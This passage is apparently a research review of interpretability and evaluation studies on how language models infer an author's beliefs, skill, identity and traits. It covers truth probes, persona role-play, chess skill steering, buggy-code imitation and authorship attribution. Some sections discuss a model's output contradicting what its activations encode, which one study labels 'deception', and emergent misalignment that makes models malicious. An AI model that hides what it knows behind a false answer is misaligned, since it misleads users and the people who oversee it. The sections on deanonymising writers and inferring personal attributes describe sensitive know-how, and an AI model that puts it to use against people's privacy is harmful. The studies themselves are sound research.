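In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts alone to make models err. They gave eight base models and three instruction-tuned ones up to 40 worked examples from text-classification tasks. In the misleading prompts, they rotated the labels, for example by labeling every positive review "negative" and vice versa. To see how an answer develops, they took the residual stream after each layer and applied the model's final output step to it, skipping the remaining layers. This is a stricter test than a probe because it only finds answers in the form the model uses to choose a word.

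Correct and incorrect examples led to similar accuracy up to a certain depth, which was between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J's 28 on nearly all the tasks. With incorrect examples, the full model chose the correct label 37.4% of the time. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%, so the later layers made the answers worse. But the shortened model scored 64.0% with correct examples, which means that much of the harm from the incorrect examples had already occurred by layer 16. In two other base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, switching off the late layers raised accuracy by less than three points. The middle layers therefore favour the right answer more than the output does, but the context still affects them.

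Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads in later layers attend to earlier examples similar to the current text and make the labels that followed those examples more likely. They identified five such heads in GPT-J using a toy task. Removing them closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect prompts, averaged over 14 other datasets.

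This mechanism doesn't require the model to represent an author, because a head that copies the label from a similar example would behave the same way whether the writer was mistaken, lying or using the words in a new sense. Rotated labels may just define a new task in which "negative" means positive. But when the researchers replaced the two sentiment labels with "A" and "B", stopping early no longer gave better than chance accuracy, so the usual meaning of the labels matters to the result. This still doesn't show that the model represents somebody who believes the wrong labels.

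### Disagreements that involve no hidden truth

Even without misleading context, a base model can give a wrong answer while a probe on its activations gives the right one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a model is asked whether Sting is a police officer. The model answers yes with a probability of 0.70, while a probe classifies that answer as false. Sting is not a police officer, but he sang in a band called the Police. The model may represent the correct answer and be imitating an author who doesn't know it, though the example doesn't establish this.

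Liu and colleagues tested how often this description fits, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions. They sorted disagreements between the probe and the model's output by how confident each was. In "confabulation", the output is confident but wrong, and the probe has low confidence. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the output are each more accurate on different questions. They use "deception", without implying intent, only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. Only these cases look like stored knowledge that the output contradicts.

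| Questions | GPT-J's answers | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (search queries) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many mistakes. Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed the CREAK result. On SciQ, combining the probe with the output beat either alone, so the output must contain information that the probe misses. The probes also had an unfair advantage, because they had trained on labelled questions and the models had not. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK.

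A wrong answer from the model when the probe gives the correct one is therefore weak evidence that the model is representing a mistaken author. The model may be uncertain, or it may compute the two answers differently. To show that the wrong answer reflects a belief the model attributes to the author, an experiment has to change the author and hold the facts fixed.

### Darwin and the aether

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) did this with historical figures, though in chat models. Charles Darwin would have agreed that a luminiferous aether carries light, but denied that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so a probe that reads only the facts should score them alike, whereas one that reads the persona's beliefs should score the first much higher. The researchers used 15 personas, of which ten were named people and five were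 general types from a period. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the persona would believe and another 120 false statements, on matching topics, that the persona would reject.

They induced the personas in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways: a system prompt, up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and Open Character Training, a longer process that trains the model on a written description of the character and on its reflections about itself. For comparison, they made models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious far beyond that subject.

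To measure the effect, they used a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. They also had the model assert each claim, then challenged it, and separately asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Change in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
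|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different claims, including denials of historical atrocities. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave the persona's identity correctly 98.4% of the time, but the persona's false beliefs still scored only 0.43, against 0.86 for true statements that the persona accepted. Most of that 0.43 was already present before the fine-tuning. In their summary of the study, Sturgeon and colleagues quote a dialogue in which the fine-tuned Darwin, challenged about the aether, stayed in character but dropped the claim, replying that he was no physicist and should not have sounded so certain.

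They conclude that light role-play changes what a model writes but leaves its representation of truth almost intact. Role-play did have some effect, as all four methods lowered the truth probe's scores more for falsehoods the persona would reject than for falsehoods it would accept. But a second probe, trained to tell these two groups apart, had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth probe. This is consistent with the model storing truth and the persona's beliefs separately, although chance alone would also give a cosine near zero.

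One weakness of the study as evidence about authors is that each statement appeared in the user's turn, so the probe scored something a user had said to Darwin rather than a claim by Darwin himself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's turn. They had to read Llama at layer 56 of 80, because the probe fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 under the chat format. Their figures for light role-play therefore don't cover the middle layers, where Mallen and colleagues had found the truth easiest to transfer.

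von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on answers that three chat models had themselves written as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other mistaken characters. They placed both the character's false answer and the correct one after the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt. Many failed. In further tests, the researchers set truth against something that usually accompanies it, such as a persona's private belief (one prompt states that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13), the more likely answer, or obedience to an instruction. Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers conflicting with instructions, passed all three and separated the characters' falsehoods from the truth better than the others. So the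 correct answer remained linearly readable while the model was in character, and the earlier probes had partly learned something else.

Other results show that scores along a fixed direction can change with the speaker. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe for factual answers in the chat model Gemma 3 27B and replayed conversations in which an AI claims to be conscious or divine. Basic science facts kept their scores, but the scores for answers about the subject of the conversation reversed, from about a third of the way through the layers onwards. When two speakers argued about whether they were conscious, the representation began to oscillate. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. The correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who "you"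 refers to, so if the conversation has replaced the Assistant with a conscious character, "yes" may be correct for that character. Even so, the reversal would show that the model tracks who is speaking. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a related effect for short factual answers in Qwen2.5-7B, where the scores from a probe fitted to the model's first answer change with the answer the model keeps after the user replies.

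### How far knowledge and attributed belief are separate

Probes can often read the correct answer from a model's activations even when the text is false. The evidence is strongest in base models fine-tuned to give wrong answers when the named author is Bob, where probes transferred from one named author to another. In chat models, this finding holds well for general facts but less well for the topic of the conversation. There is less evidence for unmodified base models. Chinchilla's activations contained both the correct answer and Alice's, and GPT-J's middle layers were more accurate than its output, but neither experiment shows that the model attributed the competing answer to someone as a belief.

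A cautious reading is that both the facts and the author's belief are represented through much of the network, and that later layers give increasing weight to the answer that suits the context. The layers don't divide neatly into facts in the middle and belief at the end. Farquhar and colleagues found Alice's opinion at layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80, Lampinen and colleagues saw answers begin to switch about a third of the way up, and probes could still read the truth from the last layer of the models trained on Bob.

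Being able to read two answers from the model also doesn't mean that it stores them separately. It may store the facts in its parameters and infer the blogger's mistake from the preceding text each time. One could test this in a base model by finding a direction for what the blogger believes and steering along it. The blog should then send its readers to a different city to see Parliament House, while an encyclopedia article quoted in the same prompt should still give Canberra. None of these studies steered a base model this way.

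These tests also can't fully separate stored knowledge from truth, because their labels come from the real world. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the Assistant got wrong, which ensures that the model knows the answers but also removes the cases where its knowledge differs from the facts. If a model had learned that Australia's capital was Sydney, a probe for its stored knowledge should report Sydney, and these tests would count that as an error.

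## The author's skill and expertise

Unlike truthfulness, which concerns what an author asserts, skill limits what the author can do. A chess beginner and a grandmaster will often choose different moves in the same position, and a first-year student and a senior engineer will write different next lines of the same program. A model that predicts weak authors' text well must therefore sometimes write worse than it could.

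Suppose a chess player can take a pawn, but doing so loses the queen. Beginners take the pawn 60% of the time and experts 5% of the time. If the model assigns probability $p$ to what actually happens, its training loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. On beginners' games, a model that assigns the blunder a 60% probability has an average loss of 0.97 bits, while one that assigns it the experts' 5% has an average loss of 2.62 bits. Training on these games therefore pushes the network towards predicting the bad move, even if some part of it has computed a better one. If the model then takes over a beginner's game, it will take the pawn more often than not.

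### Player skill in a chess model

Chess is the cleanest place to look for an estimate of skill, because players have ratings based on their results. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The records gave the moves in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without the rules or the players' ratings. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. That level plays at roughly 1300 Elo. (On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points.)

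Karvonen first trained linear probes to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Their average error was 150 points. However, most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even probes on an untrained network with random parameters had an average error of only 215. He then trained probes to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, leaving out those in between. Accuracy was 90.5% on the trained network and 69.3% on the untrained one. The untrained network's activations still depend on the moves, so a probe can reach 69.3% from the moves alone, perhaps by using the choice of opening. The additional accuracy on the trained network depends on something it learned.

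To find out whether the model uses this information, Karvonen computed a skill vector by subtracting its mean activations on 2,000 games by weak players from its mean activations on 2,000 games by strong players. While the model played Stockfish, he added a small multiple of this vector at every character to strengthen its play, or subtracted it to weaken its play. He also ran games in which the first 20 moves were random. The table gives the percentage of points the model scored over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

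| Network and starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

In games from the standard starting position, subtracting the vector from the larger network lowered its rating by about 490 points by the Elo formula, while adding it raised the rating by only about 20. Karvonen suggests that the network had little room to improve, because the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above its ability. In games from random positions, adding the vector raised the rating by about 230 points. A game that opens with 20 random moves looks like one between very weak players, and the rating probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The network seems to have continued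 these games as a weak player would, although it could play much better.

The drop in performance is weak evidence on its own, since almost any disturbance to a chess-playing network will make it play worse. Karvonen made sure that the steered networks still played legal moves more than 98% of the time, but he compared them with unsteered networks, not with networks steered by a random vector of the same size. The improvement is harder to explain as a side effect of disturbing the network. It could still reflect something narrower than player skill, because weak players' games also reach messier positions, and the vector might move the activations towards those typical of orderly positions.

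The result may not carry over to prose for several reasons. Every game in Karvonen's data has the same subject and the same goal, and each player has a single rating. A writer's expertise depends on the subject, and a cardiologist may know nothing about plumbing. Style is also an unreliable sign of expertise, since an expert writing for children will use simple words and a quack can learn to sound technical. Chess records contain little other information about the players, so skill may be the most useful trait for a model to infer. Web text contains evidence of many other traits, and it has no equivalent of a game's result to indicate how skilled the author was.

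### Playing better than every player in the data

A model that imitates its authors can sometimes outperform the best of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks of the same size as Karvonen's larger one on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500 on Glicko-2, a different rating scale. The networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but the one capped at 1500 did not outperform its players.

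The improvement depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the program that draws moves favours the likeliest ones. At a temperature of 1, it draws from the model's distribution unchanged. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues assume that each of $k$ players is equally likely to have made any given move, so a perfect predictor learns a mixture $\bar f$ that gives their distributions $f_1, \dots, f_k$ equal weight. If $R$ is the average quality of the moves, then

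$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The averaged play is as good as the players are on average, so under these assumptions a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player.

A model that chooses the most probable move can outperform every player it imitates. Suppose one player has mastered openings, another middlegames and a third endgames, and each plays at random outside their own phase. Every position has ten legal moves, one of them best. In an endgame, the third player always finds the best move and the others find it 10% of the time, so a model that averages the three players gives it a probability of 0.4 and each of the nine other moves 0.067. If the three phases are equally common, each player finds the best move 40% of the time overall, and so does the model at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, the model finds it every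 time. This works like a majority vote, in which the players' errors lose because they are spread over different moves.

In line with this, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, mostly through large gains in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 network's failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, the moves in its training games varied less than those in the other two sets, so there were fewer scattered errors for a low temperature to remove. They describe the effect as removing errors and claim no new reasoning ability. In a follow-up with simulated experts, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it "skill denoising" and distinguish it from two other ways of surpassing the data, "skill selection" and "skill generalization".

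A majority vote doesn't require an estimate of who is playing, so a model can outperform the players it was trained on without inferring anything about them. This result is therefore not evidence that it does infer anything. Voting also fails when most of the likely players make the same mistake. In the beginner's game above, lowering the temperature would make the model take the pawn every time, because 60% of beginners do. To avoid the blunder, the model would have to predict a different kind of player, which Karvonen's vector appears to make it do.

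### Buggy code after buggy code

As with chess games, researchers can measure the quality of programs independently, in this case by running tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on public Python code from GitHub. Because this training still consisted of predicting what people had written, Codex is close to a base model. One version, trained to write descriptions of code, produced the comment "I just found this function online", which resembles what some programmers write.

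The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 problems, with errors such as a loop that runs once too often. They then tested Codex on 158 problems, placing three solved examples before each one. Codex wrote correct code less often when the examples contained bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the model to write correct code despite the earlier bugs helped only a little. The researchers doubted that confusion from the odd examples was a large factor, because such bugs are very common on GitHub.

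*Inverse Scaling* (2023) treats the result as unwanted imitation, since buggy code in the training data is likely to precede more buggy code. Larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. The growing gap would make sense if larger models were better at recognising a careless programmer. But the examples might also have taught Codex that solutions in this document don't match their descriptions. A researcher could separate these explanations by checking whether buggy examples also lead to other signs of carelessness, such as missing comments and poor variable names.

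Later models also have trouble with buggy code, though not always for the same reason. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models the first part of a solution and had them finish it. Depending on the model, they solved 41.1% to 54.9% of problems on the first attempt when that part had no potential bug, 0.5% to 3.1% when it had one, and 3.9% to 9.3% when they were given no partial code. In 90% of the failures, however, the bug did not change the completions the model usually wrote. The model continued as if the code were fine, which is the opposite of inferring a poor programmer. The bugs in the Codex test could not directly break the new function because they were in earlier, separate ones.

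*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and StarCoder, on bug-prone code. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of it correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary code. Of the bugs the models produced, 44.44% were identical to bugs programmers had made before. These exact matches suggest that the models memorised particular mistakes, which they could do without estimating anyone's skill. The models are all well behind current ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how often today's systems continue bugs.

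Researchers have also looked for code quality in activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found directions in a base model that detect incorrect code with an F1 score of 0.821. Steering was much less successful, fixing 4.04% of solutions and corrupting 14.66%. The directions still worked after instruction tuning, which suggests that chat training reuses what pretraining has built. But they concern whether a piece of code is correct, and good programmers also make mistakes on hard problems. A closer parallel to Karvonen's vector would come from comparing code by strong and weak programmers on the same tasks, then testing whether it changes the number of bugs in a new function. (Fine-tuning on insecure code raises a separate question about chat training.)

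### Probes of expertise in prose

In prose, the topic and setting can easily reveal an author's level. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from 6,049 essays. The essays came from nine collections in seven languages, with labels on the standard European scale from A1, for beginners, to C2. They probed seven embedding models, which are language models trained further to represent texts for tasks such as search, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

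The researchers measured agreement with the labels using quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and large errors lower the score more than small ones. When the training and test essays came from the same mix of collections, the best probe scored 0.740, while a classifier that used only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446. But when they left a whole collection out of training and tested on it, the average probe score fell from 0.587 to 0.379, and the average advantage over the classifier fell from 0.141 to 0.043.

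A probe could predict proficiency well by recognising the language or the exam question, much as the forum probe recognised medicine, because the collections differ in level. Of the 806 Italian essays, 96% are at levels A2 or B1, while 76% of one set of English essays are at B2 or above. Leaving a collection out of training exposes reliance on these cues, but it is a harsh test. The probe must often predict proficiency in a language absent from its training data, with labels that different raters assigned by different methods. The probes may still have found a real measure of skill that holds only within one language.

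Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, controlled for topic more directly. They built an expertise vector from sentences that don't mention a topic, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They then gave three chat models questions from 20 professions, each followed by a statement of the user's job. For the same question, the activations usually lay further along the vector when the job was relevant to it. The question's topic can't explain this difference, but how well the job title fits the question might.

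Steering along the vector made the answers harder to read, as measured by sentence length, syllable counts and the share of uncommon words. It also changed hiring recommendations for 111 applicants for an IT job. Gemma 2 2B recommended hiring 49.6% of them without steering, 74.6% with the vector added and 24.8% with it subtracted. In Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the vector lowered the rate but adding it had no effect. The vector was also similar to vectors for several other workplace qualities, so it may represent general merit as much as expertise. Neither test checked whether steering made the answers more accurate, which would be the equivalent in prose of winning more games.

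Fuentes and Mueller also tested how models respond to what a user claims about himself, not to skill they have to infer from his writing, but their comparison with base models is still useful. In the base versions, naming a relevant job raised both the expertise score and the reading level of the text that followed. A base model may be continuing in the voice of the person who asked, whom it would expect to write like an expert. After instruction tuning, the reading level differed much more between responses to adults and children, and between responses to graduates and people who never went to college. A chat model answers as the Assistant, so these larger differences suggest that it has learned to adjust its language to the user.

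## The author's identity, background and style

Fuentes and Mueller's prompts stated the user's job, but a base model reading a forum post has to infer such details, if it infers them at all. Three abilities are easily confused. A model may recognise a particular writer whose work was in its training data. It may detect that two texts are by the same writer without knowing who that is. Or it may classify the writer by age, sex, nationality or occupation.

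Only the first needs a memory of the person. In the mixture formula for next-word prediction, $a$ would have to range over individuals, and the model's parameters would have to hold something about how each of them writes. Placing a writer in a group needs knowledge of groups, and much of that knowledge is about subject matter. Comparing two texts can rely on style alone, and a base model already computes a quantity that bears on it. For two texts $t_1$ and $t_2$,

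$$\log \frac{P(t_2 \mid t_1)}{P(t_2)}$$

is the amount by which reading the first makes the second easier to predict. A shared writer should raise it, because people keep their habits from one text to the next. A shared topic raises it too, and this problem affects nearly all the evidence on identity.

### Recognising a known writer

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked chat models who wrote a single text, without giving them a list of candidates, web access or writing samples. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews, which 3,342 people had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The model also gave the correct username for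 31% of recent Reddit comments.

The model could have memorised how these people write elsewhere and what they write about. A model can't name the writer behind even a distinctive style unless that style was in its training data. In separate queries, the researchers gave the model only a name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, it named 69% of commenters with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those with none. The same pattern appeared when the writer was a language model. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model behind about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, and behind none of the texts from 24 models released in 2026.

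The human texts were real, but their topics varied freely. To test how well topic alone identifies an author, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 new papers on language processing and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. Given the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time, and given the full text and asked who wrote it, 76% of the time. So a broad topic is usually not enough. But a full paper also reveals a much narrower topic, the datasets its authors use and the work they cite, so the 23-point gain over the title and abstract doesn't necessarily come from style. Citations can be a strong clue by themselves. Among 1,559 published peer reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of those that didn't.

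A paraphrasing test separates wording from content somewhat better. The researchers had another chat model, Gemini 4 Argon, rewrite texts to hide the author's style but keep the meaning. On a private set of 398 reviews by six people, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. Recognition seems to have depended largely on wording for the reviews and hardly at all for the papers, although rewriting may also remove some content that helps identify the author.

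The models' explanations suggest a similar mixture. Fable 5.2 correctly named one reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, citing his description of himself as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. None of these would identify a person alone, but together they leave few candidates. However, the explanation is also text the model generated, and it may not describe how the model reached the name.

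### Telling whether two texts share a writer

All of those results come from chat models, which can reason at length before they answer. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested base models by reading their activations, without asking them any questions. It averaged a model's final-layer activations over the tokens of each document, then compared documents by cosine similarity. The test set had 21,002 query documents and 21,808 candidates, all real text, in ten languages.

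With the base model Llama 3 8B, the five closest candidates included a document by the same author for 25.4% of queries, while random choice would almost never succeed. The best of 47 neural models, one trained to represent texts for search, reached 25.8%, and Llama's chat-trained version scored about the same as the base model. A method comparing only short strings of letters reached 19.7%. The gap was larger in English (27.0% against 14.6%), but in Arabic the letter-string method did slightly better than every neural model tested.

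Huang and colleagues also measured how well the same cosines separate matching pairs from non-matching ones. Llama 3 8B had an AUC of 0.967, but this greatly overstates how well it recognizes authors. The non-matching pairs come from the whole pool, so many of them combine, say, a Korean poem with a German news report, and language or genre is enough to tell those apart. The search task is harder because the right document has to score higher than the closest wrong ones. Neither task holds topic constant. The researchers also split overly long documents into pieces, so some matching pairs may be two passages from the same novel. A base model's activations evidently contain information that helps to match authors, but these scores can't show how much of it is about the author.

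An earlier benchmark, *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024), used opinion articles by 13 *Guardian* writers to test whether chat models can recognize an author when topic is misleading. Every matching pair had one author and two topics, and every non-matching pair had one topic and two authors. With 100 pairs of each kind, GPT-4 Turbo identified 51.3% of the matching pairs, and 74.2% of its "same author" verdicts were correct, which means it also called about 18% of the non-matching pairs a match. Three of the other four chat models did no better than chance, and one of them, Baichuan2, called nearly every pair a match. These models are long out of date, so we can infer little about current ones from these scores. The design is still the right one, and it should also be used to test a base model's activations.

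Another way to deal with topic is to take it out of the prediction. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes a method that starts by having a chat model rewrite each text $t$ in a neutral style, as $N(t)$. A second model then sees the first text in both versions and the second text in its neutral version only, and the method scores how well that model predicts the original wording of the second text:

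$$\log P\left[t_2 \mid N(t_2);\, t_1,\, N(t_1)\right]$$

The neutral version supplies the content of $t_2$, so the model mostly has to predict how the author phrased it. The first text, $t_1$, helps to the extent that its style carries over. Suppose the score is −204 with a sample by one candidate author and −210 with a sample by another. The text is then about 400 times as probable given the first candidate's sample ($e^6 \approx 403$). If the neutral version leaves out some of the content, $t_1$ can also help predict what is missing, so how well the score separates style from content depends on the quality of the rewriting.

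This method suits base models because it uses next-token probabilities directly. It also shows why a shared writer could matter for a model trained only to predict text. If the model can pick up an unfamiliar writer's phrasing from one sample, it doesn't need the writer's name or biography.

### Inferring age, sex and other traits

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that language models can infer strangers' personal attributes from their writing. The researchers collected 520 real Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes from the comments. GPT-4, a chat model, did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age, 71.6% for occupation and 62.5% for income. When given the first part of longer comments, the models almost never reproduced the rest, so memory of the posts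 doesn't explain the result.

The study did not hold topic constant, and much of the evidence was in what people said. In one illustrative comment, the writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 placed the writer there. That inference requires knowledge of Australian traffic rules and does not depend on prose style. Using a commercial tool to remove explicit places, dates, ages and similar details lowered accuracy on location from about 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell by 41 points on the attributes that human readers had found easiest to infer, but by only 8 on the hardest, because those already depended on indirect clues.

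The researchers produced the labels by reading the profiles and recording what they inferred, with access to forum names and sometimes a search engine. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement between GPT-4 and a careful human reader. The target was the implied author, in the sense used for the forum post about the fire inspection, so a user who lied consistently about his age would have been labelled with the age he claimed. A second test avoids this problem by using a balanced set of Twitter accounts labelled with the owner's gender. GPT-4 was right for 90.2% of 1,900 accounts, compared with 82.2% for the best specialised system in a 2018 competition, which used a different sample. This test did not control for topic either.

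The author a text implies can differ from its real author even when nobody is lying. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The boy wrote the most formal answer, beginning with the remark that happiness has "numerous interpretations depending on the person", while the 45-year-old wrote about wanting hockey tickets. Lee had six chat models match the answers to the writers and, in a separate condition, estimate each writer's age without any options.

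| Model | All answers, matched correctly | Boy's answer, matched correctly | Boy's age, estimated correctly | Average confidence when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 92% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 71% | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 19% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% | 0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 10% | 0% | 88% |

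Random guessing would match a third of the answers. An estimate of the boy's age counted as correct if it was within three years or gave a range that included his age. Even the best models estimated his age badly, so their success at matching probably came in large part from ruling out the other two writers. The weaker models mostly attributed the boy's answer to the woman.

Lee used real answers to one question, which is rare in this area, but tested only three of them. The 1,081 sessions show how consistently the models treat those three answers, but can't show how often the models misjudge age in general. Lee chose the answers because they run against the usual association between formal writing and age. If formal, hedged answers do mostly come from adults, a model that predicts text well should guess an adult here and be wrong. The labels also combine age with sex, so some of the errors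 may be about sex.

For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated or inversely related to whether the answer was correct. By contrast, when Fable 5.2 named individual writers with at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. Adding a one-sentence reminder that people may adapt their style to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 points. That model had evidently been treating the boy's formality as one of his traits rather than a response to sitting an exam that a teacher would mark.

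### Identity in the activations

Specialists in authorship have long counted features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "we" and "the", so these are obvious things to look for if a model keeps track of who is writing. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) looked for them in encoders, networks that read a whole passage at once and produce activations instead of a continuation. These encoders are not base models in the sense used here, and the researchers had fine-tuned them to recognise authorship. Each matching pair of passages came from two real research papers by the same team, and the non-matching passage usually came from a different team in the same field, which holds topic roughly constant.

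The encoders differed only in how they compared two passages. One averaged the activations over all tokens first, and the others compared tokens or pairs of tokens directly. The token-by-token version placed 48.5% of the matching passages in its first 20 results, compared with 12.1% for the averaging version. Yet linear probes could read the style features about equally well from each version at every layer, and could also read them from an ordinary search model that had no training in authorship. The probes read average word length best, with an $R^2$ of about 0.58.

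The cues were therefore present whether or not the network used them well. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already put the cues there, which is plausible, although the search model had also received its own further training.

They then tried to locate where authorship affects the comparison. They ran a non-matching passage through the encoder, replaced its activations at one layer with those of the matching passage, and checked whether the score favoured the match again. It did so reliably from layer 10 in the averaging version and from layer 15 or 16 in the others. These layer numbers need caution because, if the replacement covered every token, all later layers should have computed exactly what they compute for the matching passage, and the score should have recovered from any layer. If the difference between the versions holds up, it means that where the network combines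 cues to authorship depends on the training task.

The most direct evidence on nationality comes from a probe that Jackson and colleagues trained on texts by a chat model, which was prompted to write on the same topics as British and as Chinese academics. They also trained probes for whether the persona was a student or a researcher and whether the persona worked in English or Chinese, which were right for 96% and 87% of held-out texts. Both worked best at the same layer as the nationality probe, but the team didn't test whether the three probes used the same direction.

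The nationality probe responded most strongly to different kinds of words in the British and Chinese texts. In the British texts, these words were more often hedges (3.4% of cases, against 2.3% in the Chinese texts) and emphatic expressions (3.1% against 2.1%), and they included "considerable" and "uncertainty". In the Chinese texts, they included "globalization" and "international". Of the six layers examined, layer 10 showed the clearest difference in vocabulary, while layers 2 and 30 showed the clearest differences in how nouns were modified. The effects were small, but they suggest that even this one attribute consists of several cues that the network handles at different depths.

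They also show the risk of using text written on request. Earlier research on human writing found more emphatic expressions in abstracts from Chinese-language journals than in those from English-language ones, but the probe picked out the opposite pattern. A model prompted to write as a British academic produces its own idea of one, which may exaggerate stereotypes or invent differences. The same reservation applies to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used synthetic authors. It reports that personal attributes such as age can be predicted from a model's internal state, even for authors not used to fit the predictor.

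### One variable or a bundle of cues

For writers the model doesn't know, identity seems to be a collection of cues from different sources, such as spelling, sentence structure, favourite subjects and stated facts. Changing one cue can leave the others in place. Paraphrasing removed most of the cues that identified reviewers but few of those that identified paper authors. The 17-year-old's formality suggested the wrong age, and several models had no other cue to weigh against it.

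Writers familiar to the model may be an exception, because a name can connect the cues. For 565 Reddit accounts, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and a forum, and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. It named the right user from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had both labelled familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that met neither condition. The model can apparently use what it learned about these users both to recognise them and to write as them, as Andreas's account would predict for an author the model has represented. However, a mention of the user's favourite subject could have revealed who was being imitated, and the same model both wrote and judged the comments.

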